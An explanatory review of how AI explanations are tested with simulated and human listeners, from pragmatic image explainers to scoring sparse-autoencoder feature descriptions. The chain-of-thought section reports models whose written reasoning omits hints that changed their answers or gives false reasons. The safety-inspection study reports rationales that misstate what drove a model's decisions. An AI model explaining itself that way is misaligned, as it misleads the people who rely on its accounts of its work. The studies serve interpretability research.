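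DPO requires only judgments of which of two explanations is better, so people could in principle provide them, even though nobody can write down a formula for how people understand explanations. In these experiments, the simulated listener provided the judgments.

### How often the simulated listener guessed correctly

Teneggi and colleagues compared this speaker with a "literal" one, trained with $\alpha = 0$ to make true claims without regard to the listener. They trained a separate listener on each speaker's explanations.

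| Images | Possible labels | Claims | V-IP | Literal | Pragmatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 200 | 6 | 26.17% | 13.49% | 52.76% |
| ImageNet | 300 | 12 | 51.05% | 33.72% | 67.10% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 2 | 4 | – | 84.62% | 98.72% |

A speaker that considered the listener achieved 45% of the possible improvement over the literal speaker on birds, 50% on ImageNet and 92% on X-rays.

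The X-ray test set had 234 scans, so the listener failed to guess the classifier's answer on only three. But the classifier itself was right on just 78% of the scans, so it was wrong on 51, and the explanations must have led the listener to the wrong diagnosis in at least 48 of those cases. This counts as success in the game, where the aim is to convey what the classifier predicted, but a doctor who took the explanations as evidence about the patient would have been misled. Because there are only two possible labels, the speaker needs to convey just one yes-or-no answer, which it can easily do by choosing among 12 findings, whatever the findings mean. The pragmatic speaker's claims about X-rays were less accurate than the literal speaker's, whereas on birds there was little difference.

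V-IP (variational information pursuit), an earlier method, chooses claims one at a time, each time picking the claim whose answer should reveal the most about the label, given the answers so far. It optimizes directly against a known listener, so it can't learn from preferences alone. It also first needs a model trained to recognize the claims, and none was available for the X-rays.

V-IP overtakes the pragmatic speaker when explanations exceed 6 or 12 claims on birds (the paper gives both figures) and 40 on ImageNet. Teneggi and colleagues suspect that choosing one claim at a time is short-sighted when only a few are allowed. The ImageNet advantage may have little practical value, because human studies in *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (2023) found that explanations become much less useful beyond 32 concepts.

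The pragmatic speaker was successful, but it tended to give very similar explanations for every photograph of the same species, more similar than the true descriptions of those photographs were. Teneggi and colleagues don't find this surprising, since constant explanations are a good way for a speaker and listener to cooperate. But if "yellow belly, black wing, black forehead" appears with every goldfinch, it works much like the name "goldfinch", even though the fixed vocabulary prevents the speaker from stating the label itself. All three claims can be true of the species without the listener learning anything about what was visible in this particular picture.

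### When people do the guessing

An invented name helps only listeners who have learned it, so the researchers next tested the explanations on people. Forty participants studied pictures of five bird species, labelled Bird A to Bird E because a name like "black and white warbler" could give away the answer. They then read 20 explanations without seeing the photographs being explained and chose a species for each, using a picture guide if they wished. The explanations came from a random speaker, V-IP, the literal speaker, the pragmatic speaker and a "topic" speaker. The topic speaker was a pragmatic speaker trained for a listener who prefers claims about a bird's head, colours and patterns, because bills and tails can be hard to make out.

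Overall, people did better with the pragmatic speakers, and best with the topic speaker. The results for individual species are much less consistent. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Species | Pragmatic: people | Pragmatic: simulated listener | Topic: people | Topic: simulated listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American goldfinch | 52% | 100% | 79% | 96% |
| Wilson's warbler | 60% | 83% | 36% | 96% |
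| Black and white warbler | 71% | 100% | 94% | 87% |

The goldfinch and Wilson's warbler are both yellow. For the goldfinch, the topic speaker mentioned the black wings and forehead that set it apart, while the ordinary pragmatic speaker mostly described a yellow bird. For Wilson's warbler, the topic speaker listed only a yellow throat, breast, belly and underparts, which would also fit a goldfinch. None of the speakers mentioned the warbler's dark crown, which distinguishes it from the other four species. The simulated listener still identified the warbler 96% of the time, presumably because it had learned which yellow parts the speaker tends to list for each bird.

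People given the literal speaker's goldfinch explanation picked the right bird only 6% of the time, far below chance. The explanation included a cone-shaped bill and a black eye but never mentioned yellow, so people may have inferred that the bird wasn't yellow.

Each of these percentages rests on about 32 answers, so small differences mean little. A more serious limitation is how Teneggi and colleagues chose the species. They ranked the birds by how well the two pragmatic listeners did on them, then went down the list and picked five that also had a mix of shared and distinctive features. The simulated listeners were therefore right 83 to 100% of the time on these birds, compared with 53% across all 200 species. The study can show that people sometimes succeed where simulated listeners do, but not how people would do with a typical bird or with the many species that the simulated listener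 got wrong. Choosing among five options is also far easier than choosing among 200.

Guessing the label is also different from judging whether it is right. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) tested four methods for explaining image classifiers with nearly 1,000 people. The explanations encouraged people to trust predictions even when they were wrong, and weren't distinct enough for people to tell correct from incorrect predictions. Teneggi and colleagues' participants never had to judge whether a prediction was correct.

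Newer work often uses language models as listeners, which makes large comparisons practical. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Unsupervised Concept-based Explanation for Language*, use them to compare ways of explaining text models through concepts, scoring each method by how well the listener predicts the text model's outputs. They argue that earlier measures assessed only the quality of the concepts, not how well the explanation communicates them. The results for Wilson's warbler are a reason to check such scores with people, though a general-purpose language model is less likely to be adapted to the speaker's habits because the two were not trained together.

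### Properties the classifier never used

The main objection to this approach is that a speaker may succeed by citing things that played no part in the classifier's decision. Teneggi and colleagues define fidelity as truth about the photograph, so a claim that a western grebe has a red eye gets the full fidelity score if the eye in the picture is red, whether or not the classifier used it.

Two classifiers could compute the same embeddings and give the same answers to all the training photographs, even though one relies on the part of the embedding that represents eye colour and the other on the part that represents water. The speaker trains only on the embeddings, the answers, and the list of what is true of each photograph, which are identical for both classifiers. It would therefore learn to give the same explanations for both, and "red eye" would be a false explanation of the classifier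 that relies on water.

Teneggi and colleagues acknowledge that their speaker is free to say anything, and that most other methods try to find the concepts a model actually uses. They consider both aims important. Their first defence is that the speaker receives only the classifier's embedding. If the embedding contained no information about colour, claims about colour would be random and wouldn't help the listener, so training would discourage them. This rules out properties the classifier couldn't have used, but not those that are present in the embedding and make no difference to the answer, like the eye colour in the second classifier above.

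Teneggi and colleagues also compared the listener's accuracy with the classifier's for each class. They reasoned that if the explanations reflect the classifier, listeners should do better on the classes it recognizes well. The rank correlation between the two accuracies on birds was 0.58 with the pragmatic speaker and 0.25 with the literal one. On ImageNet, it was 0.73 with the pragmatic speaker and 0.41 with the literal one. They call the finding nontrivial because the speaker and listener saw only the classifier's predictions, not the true labels, and they conclude that the explanations convey information about the classifier.

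However, the correlation could have other causes. Some birds look distinctive, which makes them easier to recognize in a photograph and to describe in six claims. The fidelity reward could also produce the correlation by itself. When the classifier mistakes a grebe for an albatross, true claims about the photograph describe a grebe, and a listener who believes them won't guess "albatross". Listeners would then do worst on the species that the classifier most often gets wrong, even if none of the explanations reflected how the classifier works. The correlation does suggest that a listener's accuracy can help identify the classes on which a classifier is weak, but it can't show whether any particular claim played a part in a decision.

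Teneggi and colleagues suggest fixing the problem by counting a claim towards fidelity only if a statistical test shows that it matters to the classifier's prediction. *Zero Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision Critical Features* (2026) instead starts with the features that were critical to the decision and turns them into text. Either approach could lower the listener's score, as it would for the classifier that relies on the water behind a grebe.

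Someone who doubts one claim in an explanation can also test it directly by painting over the grebe's red eye and giving the classifier the altered photograph. If the classifier still predicts "western grebe", it didn't need the red eye, even if that detail helped many listeners guess correctly.

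## What people infer beyond the words of an explanation

An explanation can cite a real cause and still give the reader a false idea of how the system works. In the University of Gothenburg thesis *What do you base that conclusion on?*, Berman (2026) imagines a bank that adds up the digits of each applicant's annual income and grants the loan if the sum is even. Someone who earns €31,000 gets the loan because the digits add up to 4. The bank tells all applicants that it decided on the basis of their income, which is true. But a low earner whom the bank turns down will wrongly conclude that their income was too low, and a high earner who gets the loan will wrongly conclude that theirs was high enough.

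Real systems give similarly vague explanations. In 2020 the Swedish public employment service introduced a neural network that predicts whether a jobseeker will find work within six months. It lists ten factors that influenced each prediction, such as the person's city, but not how they influenced it. One caseworker told interviewers that you "cannot really figure out why one got that decision".

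People don't always notice what an explanation leaves out. Berman cites an experiment in which people felt they understood an AI system better after reading an explanation, even if it revealed nothing about how the system worked. In another, some participants assumed that each factor always pushed the prediction in the same direction, and called the exceptions "illogical".

People bring these assumptions from dealing with each other. They explain behaviour by beliefs and intentions whether or not these cause it, a habit that *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* describes as social attribution. Heider and Simmel found that people do this even with animated shapes. The habit seems somewhat weaker with AI, since people drew weaker implicatures from messages they believed ChatGPT had sent than from an adult's messages. Grice's maxims give a rough list of what can go wrong.

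| Maxim | Fault in the explanation | What a reader may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Leaves out a factor that decided the answer | That factor didn't matter |
| Quality | Gives a false reason | The system had that reason |
| Relation | Cites something that made little difference | It made a large difference |
| Manner | Is hard to read accurately | A factor mattered more, or less, than it did |

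### A decisive factor left out

A reader who expects an explanation to be complete enough will infer that any factor it leaves out didn't matter. The goldfinch description that never mentioned yellow may have misled people this way.

Readers have many chances to make this mistake with the written reasoning of language models. A reasoning model writes out a *chain of thought* before it answers, and people often treat this text as a record of how it reached the answer. To test whether the text is such a record, researchers plant a hint in the question, find the cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports this test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, in 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged the hints that changed their answers between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. For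 hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with the user, the average was 53.9%. Young also reports an earlier evaluation by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints only 25% of the time.

These percentages depend on who decides what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

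What readers infer also depends on which text they see. Using a simple keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 such cases and finds that the reasoning and answer diverged in 55.4% of them. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the best record in Young's study, but its reasoning and answers diverged 92.5% of the time, so someone who saw only its answers would have had a very different impression of its candour from someone who read its reasoning.

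When an explanation doesn't mention a hint, a reader should conclude more from the omission if the model usually acknowledges the hints that sway it. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that a hint decided the answer, and the model never credits a hint that had no effect. If the model acknowledges 90% of the hints that sway it, the omission lowers the chance to 9%. If it acknowledges 40%, the omission lowers the chance only to 37.5%. Readers rarely know this rate, which varies. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that all 15 models it tested were less open about a preference that they had to infer, or that reached them through a tool, than about one the user stated directly.

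*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defends the models by arguing that reasoning can be incomplete without being unfaithful. If a model mentions a hint in some of its attempts at a question, leaving it out of another may just be a matter of selecting what to say. When the hint came from a "professor", taking 16 samples instead of one raised the score of one small model, gemma-3-4b-it, to nearly 0.9, although two others stayed below 0.5. More samples hardly helped when the hint was a pattern of black squares or metadata. The defence works for some hints, but it doesn't help a reader who sees one explanation and takes it to be complete.

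Getting a model to mention a factor may not change how that factor affects its answers. In *Beyond What They Say* (2026), a model that reads images and text was given 49 scenes along with a misleading suggestion. It made the suggested error in 43 scenes and did not mention the suggestion in 39. When the prompt attributed the suggestion to an earlier annotator and warned that it might be wrong, the model left it unmentioned in only 5 scenes but still made 43 errors. A reader who saw the suggestion mentioned might reasonably assume that the model had allowed for it.

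None of these studies asked people what they concluded from the omissions. They show that a factor's absence from an explanation is poor evidence that it didn't influence the model, but it is still unknown how many readers rely on such evidence.

### A false reason

The principle that GPT-5.2 cited for not swerving was a false reason. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, explain how highlighted words can mislead in the same way. They discuss systems in which a selector highlights some words of a text and a predictor receives only those words. Researchers usually count such highlights as faithful because the predictor receives nothing else. But readers may take them as a summary that the system made before deciding, or as evidence for a decision it had already made.

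Neither reading is reliable. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. It has also learned to imitate the highlights people make, and people would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. It therefore classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but highlights "disappointed". The reader sees an innocent mistake about one word and cannot discover the bias behind it.

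Their remedy reverses the order. The system first decides from the full text, then highlights some words and checks that it would reach the same decision from those words alone. Readers can then reasonably treat the highlights as supporting evidence, but the highlights may not have caused the decision. "Disappointed" on its own could pass the check even if "Iran" had tipped the decision on the full review.

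Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how well people resist arguments for wrong answers. They gave five groups of 25 high-school graduates eight difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right. The figures for wrong answers below follow from the accuracy and recall they report.

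| What people saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

People were more willing to accept an answer, right or wrong, when they saw an argument for it. When they also saw the case against it, they accepted wrong answers less often than people who saw the answer alone. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but people who saw the full reasoning judged just as many answers correctly overall (60%). The differences for wrong answers are also small. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 53% and 58% is about five judgements.

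An explanation may influence people even if they don't especially trust it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants trusted a model-written explanation no more than the PDF they could check the answer against. But those who had the explanation accepted more of the AI's answers and trusted the AI more than those who had only the PDF.

### An irrelevant reason

A listener who assumes a speaker is being relevant will think any factor mentioned in an explanation made a difference. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, compared the factors that four models cited with those that changed their decisions. Each model had to decide whether to inspect safety evidence before deploying a system, and give its reasons in a few sentences. When the models chose to inspect, they weighed expected gains and losses in 92 to 100% of their rationales. In that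 calculation, the probability of a problem matters as much as its severity.

The models' decisions followed a different pattern. Raising the stated probability from 10% to 70% made GPT-5.5, o3 and Sonnet 4.6 inspect only 13 to 21 percentage points more often, while raising the severity from negligible to high increased o3's inspection rate from 15% to 89%. Tafveez then changed single details in cases where a model had skipped the inspection. Removing the cost of inspecting reversed the decision in at least 91% of cases for every model. Raising the probability to 70% reversed it in 9 to 30% of cases for three of the models but in 66% for Opus 4.8, so probability did matter for Opus. The rationales could also mislead readers because they tended to leave out how the scenario presented the evidence, which could strongly affect close decisions.

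Highlights may convey a system's decision through their positions as well as through the words they mark. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier to guess a system's decision from the positions of the highlights alone. For one system's decisions on film reviews, it was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The part of a system that selects the highlights could use their positions to pass its decision to the part that makes the prediction, and a reader studying the words wouldn't notice. The result doesn't prove that this system did so.

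In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which parts of a model's reasoning mattered. They took reasoning that two models had written about school arithmetic problems, deleted earlier sentences one at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the later sentence depended on the deleted one. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each, choosing which of four earlier sentences a later one depended on. They were right 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and nobody scored above 48%. Even on the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

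One of their examples makes the result less alarming. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the sentence to explain is "Each sprint is 60 meters". A natural choice is the earlier sentence that repeats the distances. The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because the model writes something different without it. Deleting the sentence with the distances changes nothing, since they are still in the problem. Alice's tan raised the same difficulty, because either of two causes would have been enough. The participants clearly couldn't predict what makes a model write a particular sentence next, but it is less clear whether they also misjudged what information its final answer relied on.

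### A display that people misread

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) studied how people read heatmaps of text. They showed 50 people 150 short reviews each, with colours chosen at random, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important one word in each review had been to the model. They repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 people and colours from a real explanation method. The three studies produced 20,250 ratings.

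People mostly followed the colours, as they should, but the length of the word also affected their ratings in all three studies. In the first, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger patch of colour, and then fell. The effect of length was much weaker than that of colour, with a test statistic of about 4 compared with 729, and replacing the coloured words with bar charts removed it. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) reports that marking the words next to a word changed how important that word seemed.

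These are errors of perception, not implicatures, but other results come closer to the reasoning Grice described. In the first study, words with strong emotional content got higher ratings than neutral words of the same colour, which suggests that people mixed in their own view of what matters in a review. The colours were random, with no reasoning behind them, but one participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7 because they couldn't see why it would be important. Another, seeing a surname with almost no colour, wrote that the AI "probably didn't even notice the last name".

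### Leaving out a premise without misleading

An incomplete explanation can still be safe. Berman found that people, including doctors, regularly leave premises unstated when they explain their judgements in conversation. For example, "You will probably be satisfied with the surgery, because your back pain is relatively mild" assumes that milder pain makes satisfaction more likely. Listeners supply such premises themselves, so Berman looked for models about which the premise they supply must be true.

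*Generalised linear models*, which are common in medicine, have this property. They compute

$$\text{prediction} = g^{-1}\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i X_i\Big)$$

where $X_i$ is the patient's value for factor $i$, the weight $\beta_i$ is the same for every patient, and $g^{-1}$ turns the total into, for example, a probability. A higher total gives a higher prediction. Compared with an average patient, whose value is $R_i$, the factor contributes $\beta_i(X_i - R_i)$.

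Suppose the system truthfully cites "relatively mild back pain" as a reason for a high prediction. "Relatively mild" means that $X_i - R_i$ is negative, and since the contribution is positive, $\beta_i$ must be negative too. Less pain therefore raises the prediction for every patient, as the listener assumed. The proof also works in reverse, so if the system cites only the general rule that milder pain raises the prediction, the listener can correctly infer that this patient's pain is below average.

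The choice of comparison affects the wording of an explanation but not what the listener infers from it. A pain score of 4 is mild and counts in favour of surgery when compared with an average of 6, but it is severe and counts against surgery when compared with an ideal patient's score of 1. Either way, the listener learns that milder pain counts in favour of surgery in the model.

The proof fails for models in which the same factor can raise the prediction for one person and lower it for another. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, might treat mild pain as a good sign in one patient and a bad sign in another. "Relatively mild back pain" could then be a true explanation of one prediction and still lead the listener to infer a false rule, as the bank's letters do.

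Berman built the method into a tool that predicts the results of spinal surgery, and four surgeons tried it. One wrote an explanation for an imaginary patient, and it agreed with how the model worked. Another understood the tool's explanation well enough to notice a limitation of the model. This surgeon asked whether the effect of age was a curve, and a more flexible model did find a slight one, with satisfaction peaking at around 35. But one participant wondered whether to tell patients that the prediction came from people who had given similar answers, which would have been false. The proof covers the direction of an effect and which side of average a patient is on, but not everything a listener might infer. The trial had four surgeons and no comparison group, so it can't establish how often people draw the right conclusions.

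### Why one score can hide different listeners

Whether an omission misleads depends partly on who is reading. *The Dynamics of Pragmatics* (Mayn, 2026), a doctoral dissertation on reference games, reports that people's skill at drawing implicatures varied with their logical reasoning and their ability to reason about other people's minds, but not with their working memory. People might also take an ambiguous message literally if the speaker seemed incompetent, but draw an implicature from the same message if the speaker seemed competent. They revised their opinion of a speaker quickly during a game, and some were quicker than others to apply what they had learned about one speaker to the next.

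An average identification score doesn't show how the explainer chose its words or how listeners interpreted them. In the earlier example with three birds, pragmatic listeners are right 75% of the time when the explainer picks true features at random. An explainer that chooses its words informatively gets the same 75% if about 94% of its listeners are literal and the rest are pragmatic. The score may also change during the experiment as people learn the explainer's habits.

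How much an explanation helps depends on the listener's ability, even when the listener is a model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth had two language models act as judges and predict how another model would answer altered questions, such as "Do some birds fly?" instead of "Do all birds fly?" Seeing that model's explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger judge's by about 15. The stronger judge had less to gain because it could already predict more of the answers. The two judges also differed in which kinds of question the explanations helped with most.

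Details in the pictures can also produce a high score. Mayn found that visual details in the materials of several earlier reference games let people choose the right object without any pragmatic reasoning, and switched to plain shapes and colours, which were less prone to this. Mayn detected the problem by asking participants, after the last round, how they had made their choice. The same question would help in tests of AI explanations, because a listener who rejects "goldfinch" when the description never mentioned yellow makes a different mistake from one who doesn't know what a goldfinch looks like, but both lower the score equally.

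## Testing descriptions of neurons and features by picking out examples

A feature can respond to thousands of inputs, whereas a classifier's prediction concerns only one, so a description of a feature makes a claim about texts or images the describer has never seen. Researchers often test such descriptions by asking a listener to predict which new texts activate the feature. The listener is usually a language model, because there are too many features for people to check.

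Many of these features come from a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that re-expresses an activation as a combination of a few features from a very long list. For an activation $h$, it computes

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $z_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active, $f$ sets most of these values to zero, and $\hat h$ is a reconstruction of the original activation. The weights $W_{\text{enc}}$ determine what switches a feature on, and $W_{\text{dec}}$ determines what the feature adds to the reconstruction. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, puts the usual number of features at 100,000 to 10 million per model.

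### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model, and tested the descriptions by *simulation*. A listener model reads the description and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token (a word or part of a word) of some new text. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a version for SAE features. GPT-4 writes the description, and GPT-3.5 uses it to predict the activations in ten fragments of web text, five that activate the feature strongly and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predictions $c_i$ and the real activations $a_i$ over all $n$ tokens:

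$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

where $\mu$ is an average and $\sigma$ a standard deviation. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means that they are no better than guesses.

*Detection* is simpler. The listener reads the description and some passages, and says yes or no to whether each passage activates the neuron or feature. Researchers often report balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on activating and non-activating passages, so a listener who always says no scores 50%.

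In *fuzzing*, the listener sees passages with some words marked and judges whether the marked words fit the description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with a feature for the "tight end" position in American football. In the example, "tight end" is correctly marked in a sentence about the player Rob Gronkowski, while "about" and "men" are incorrectly marked in a sentence about coaches.

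A listener can sometimes do well at fuzzing without the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined one version of the scoring software. In that version's runs on Gemma models, wrongly marked passages had 19.9 marks on average and correctly marked ones had 9.2. A rule that only counted the marks scored 0.981, while the language models that read the descriptions scored 0.794. Mayn found that visual details in earlier reference games also revealed the answer.

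*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) leaves out the description. The listener sees several examples and picks out the intruder, the one that doesn't activate the feature. People were right 65% of the time on 56 features, compared with 20% by chance. This measures whether a feature's examples have anything recognizable in common. If they don't, a low detection score may not be due to a poor description.

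Scores also vary with the sample of texts. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly scored SAE features from two language models, changing one thing at a time. On one of the models, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But the ten features with the highest scores in one random sample were hardly more likely than any others to be in the top ten in another. The choice of sample accounted for 59% of the variance in that model's simulation scores, and the design of the SAE for less than 7%. Detection was the most stable method overall, while fuzzing scores changed substantially even when a description was only reworded. The average score over hundreds of features may therefore be fairly dependable even when individual scores aren't.

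### Forced choice with human judges

The largest test with people used images in place of descriptions. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, recruited over 1,900 crowd workers to judge 767 units (neurons or similar components) from nine image models. For each unit, a worker saw nine images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The worker then had to pick which of two new images activates the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time.

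When the examples were photographs, people picked correctly about 80% of the time for every model, which is 60% of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Synthetic images, which an algorithm generates to activate the unit as much as possible, helped less. Newer and larger models were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest in the comparison.

These results come from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images were among the most and least activating in the whole dataset. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for two models with less extreme pairs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Performance fell sharply with photographs and almost to chance with synthetic images. A unit that people found easy in the first version wasn't reliably easy in the harder ones. People had apparently learned to recognize a unit's most extreme images without fully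 learning what the unit responds to.

One objection is that the harder images activate the unit for a different reason than the examples do, so the examples couldn't have helped. If so, the activations might form separate clusters, but Zimmermann and colleagues found that they tapered off smoothly. This makes the objection less likely to be right but doesn't rule it out.

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. Automated listeners are much cheaper, but easy distractors cause the same problem with them.

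### How distractors decide the score

In an invented example, a feature is active only for greyhounds, but its description is "dogs". A listener reads ten texts that activate the feature and 15 random texts, and judges that a text activates the feature whenever it mentions a dog. If 1% of random texts mention dogs, the listener will get all ten activating texts right and, on average, 14.85 of the other 15, for a score of more than 99%.

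Now suppose that the other 15 texts are about poodles, beagles and other breeds. The listener says yes to all 25 and scores 40%, which is worse than the 60% they would get by always saying no. The feature, the description and the listener haven't changed. Random texts show that the feature has something to do with dogs, but only texts about other breeds show that "dogs" is too broad.

The same thing happens with real features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covers every use of "stop" still got a high simulation score, presumably because few of the other texts contained the word.

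Some recent tests include harder distractors. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) gives the listener 20 activating texts, ten that don't activate the feature at all and ten near misses. This helps, but the ten easy distractors still raise the score. If the near misses for the greyhound feature were all about other breeds, a listener given the description "dogs" would get them all wrong and still have a balanced accuracy of 75%. The same paper also scores each feature with a description written for a different feature. Like the shuffled evidence in Denamganaï's experiments, this provides a baseline that a description has to beat to count as informative.

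Having a model write new texts from a description can also show that the description is too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) does this with a feature that Neuronpedia, a public database of features, describes as being about web development instructions. Texts written from that description didn't activate the feature at all, but texts about the Dart programming language that mentioned details such as "package:flutter" activated it strongly. This check is less good at exposing descriptions that are too narrow. If the greyhound feature were described as "greyhounds on a racetrack", every text written from that description would activate it, and the check wouldn't reveal that greyhounds on sofas do too.

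### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) put these methods into one framework in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Each test compares two lists of numbers with one entry per input. List $a$ contains the neuron's activations, and list $c$ records whether the description fits each input, according to a person, a model or existing labels. The tests differ mainly in where $c$ comes from, which inputs they include, and the formula that turns the two lists into a score. Oikarinen and colleagues found that almost all of the evaluations they reviewed fit this framework.

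Suppose a neuron responds to pets, and the inputs are pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. *Recall* is the share of activating pictures that the description covers, so "animal" and "pet" both score 1. *Precision* is the share of pictures fitting the description that activate the neuron, so "dog" and "pet" both score 1. *Intersection over union* (IoU) divides the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the description by the number that do either. Only "pet" scores 1 on IoU, while "animal" scores 0.5 and "dog" 0.67.

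Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 such measures on real neurons. They took the best available description of each neuron and either randomly removed half of the inputs it covered, making it too narrow, or added random inputs until it covered twice as many, making it too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. A measure passed if its score dropped by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in every test, including versions with idealized neurons.

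The table gives their results for real neurons in vision and language models. The last column covers the invented greyhound feature again, assuming that 1,000 of 100,000 texts mention dogs and 20 of those mention greyhounds.

| Measure | Fell when too narrow | Fell when too broad | Score of "dogs" for the greyhound feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 1.00 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.02 |
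| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.99 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.995 |
| Correlation, half top and half random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | about 0.99 |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.14 |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.04 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.02 |

Only five measures passed: correlation, F1, IoU, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Many common tests use measures that failed. For example, some tests show people a neuron's most activating images and ask whether the description fits them. This amounts to measuring recall, which cannot fall when a description becomes broader. Simulation as in Bills et al. uses correlation, which passes when the inputs are a plain random sample but fails when half of them are the ones that activate the neuron most.

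The measures fail mostly because features are rarely active. In the greyhound example, the description "dogs" is wrong about all 980 texts that mention dogs but not greyhounds, yet accuracy hardly changes because these are under 1% of the 100,000 texts. When a simulated neuron was active on more than 10% of inputs, almost every measure fell as it should, but SAE features are designed to activate rarely.

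When a real description is too broad, it adds related things rather than random ones, as "dogs" adds poodles to greyhounds. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with broader categories that people actually use, and got essentially the same results. In another check, on neurons with known functions, they tested how well each measure ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. Correlation over all inputs did best, scoring 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for the half-top, half-random version. They regard passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable measure.

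A random sample of a few hundred texts may contain no greyhounds. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) addresses this by showing human raters the inputs that reveal the most about the score, then correcting the estimate for this non-random selection. This method estimates how well a description fits across all inputs at about a thirtieth of the cost of uniform sampling.

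### One description for many features

Even a description that fits its feature perfectly may fit others too. McCann analysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two language models. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. "Plural nouns" covered 101 features. Picking one feature out of 722 takes 9.5 bits of information. A label supplied 6.65 bits on average, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven features.

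Detection cannot reveal this. If two features are active in the same texts and have the same description, they get the same score, however high. McCann proposes a test in which the distractors come from similar features. For a feature $f$ and its $k$ most similar neighbours $g$, the score is

$$S(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} \Pr\big[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big]$$

where $t^+$ is a text that activates $f$ but not $g$, $t^-$ is a text that activates $g$ but not $f$, and $J$ is how likely the listener thinks it is, given the description of $f$, that the text activates $f$. If the neighbour of the greyhound feature is a poodle feature, "dogs" scores at about chance. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the test takes roughly 32 times as many calls to the listener as detection, and McCann didn't run it.

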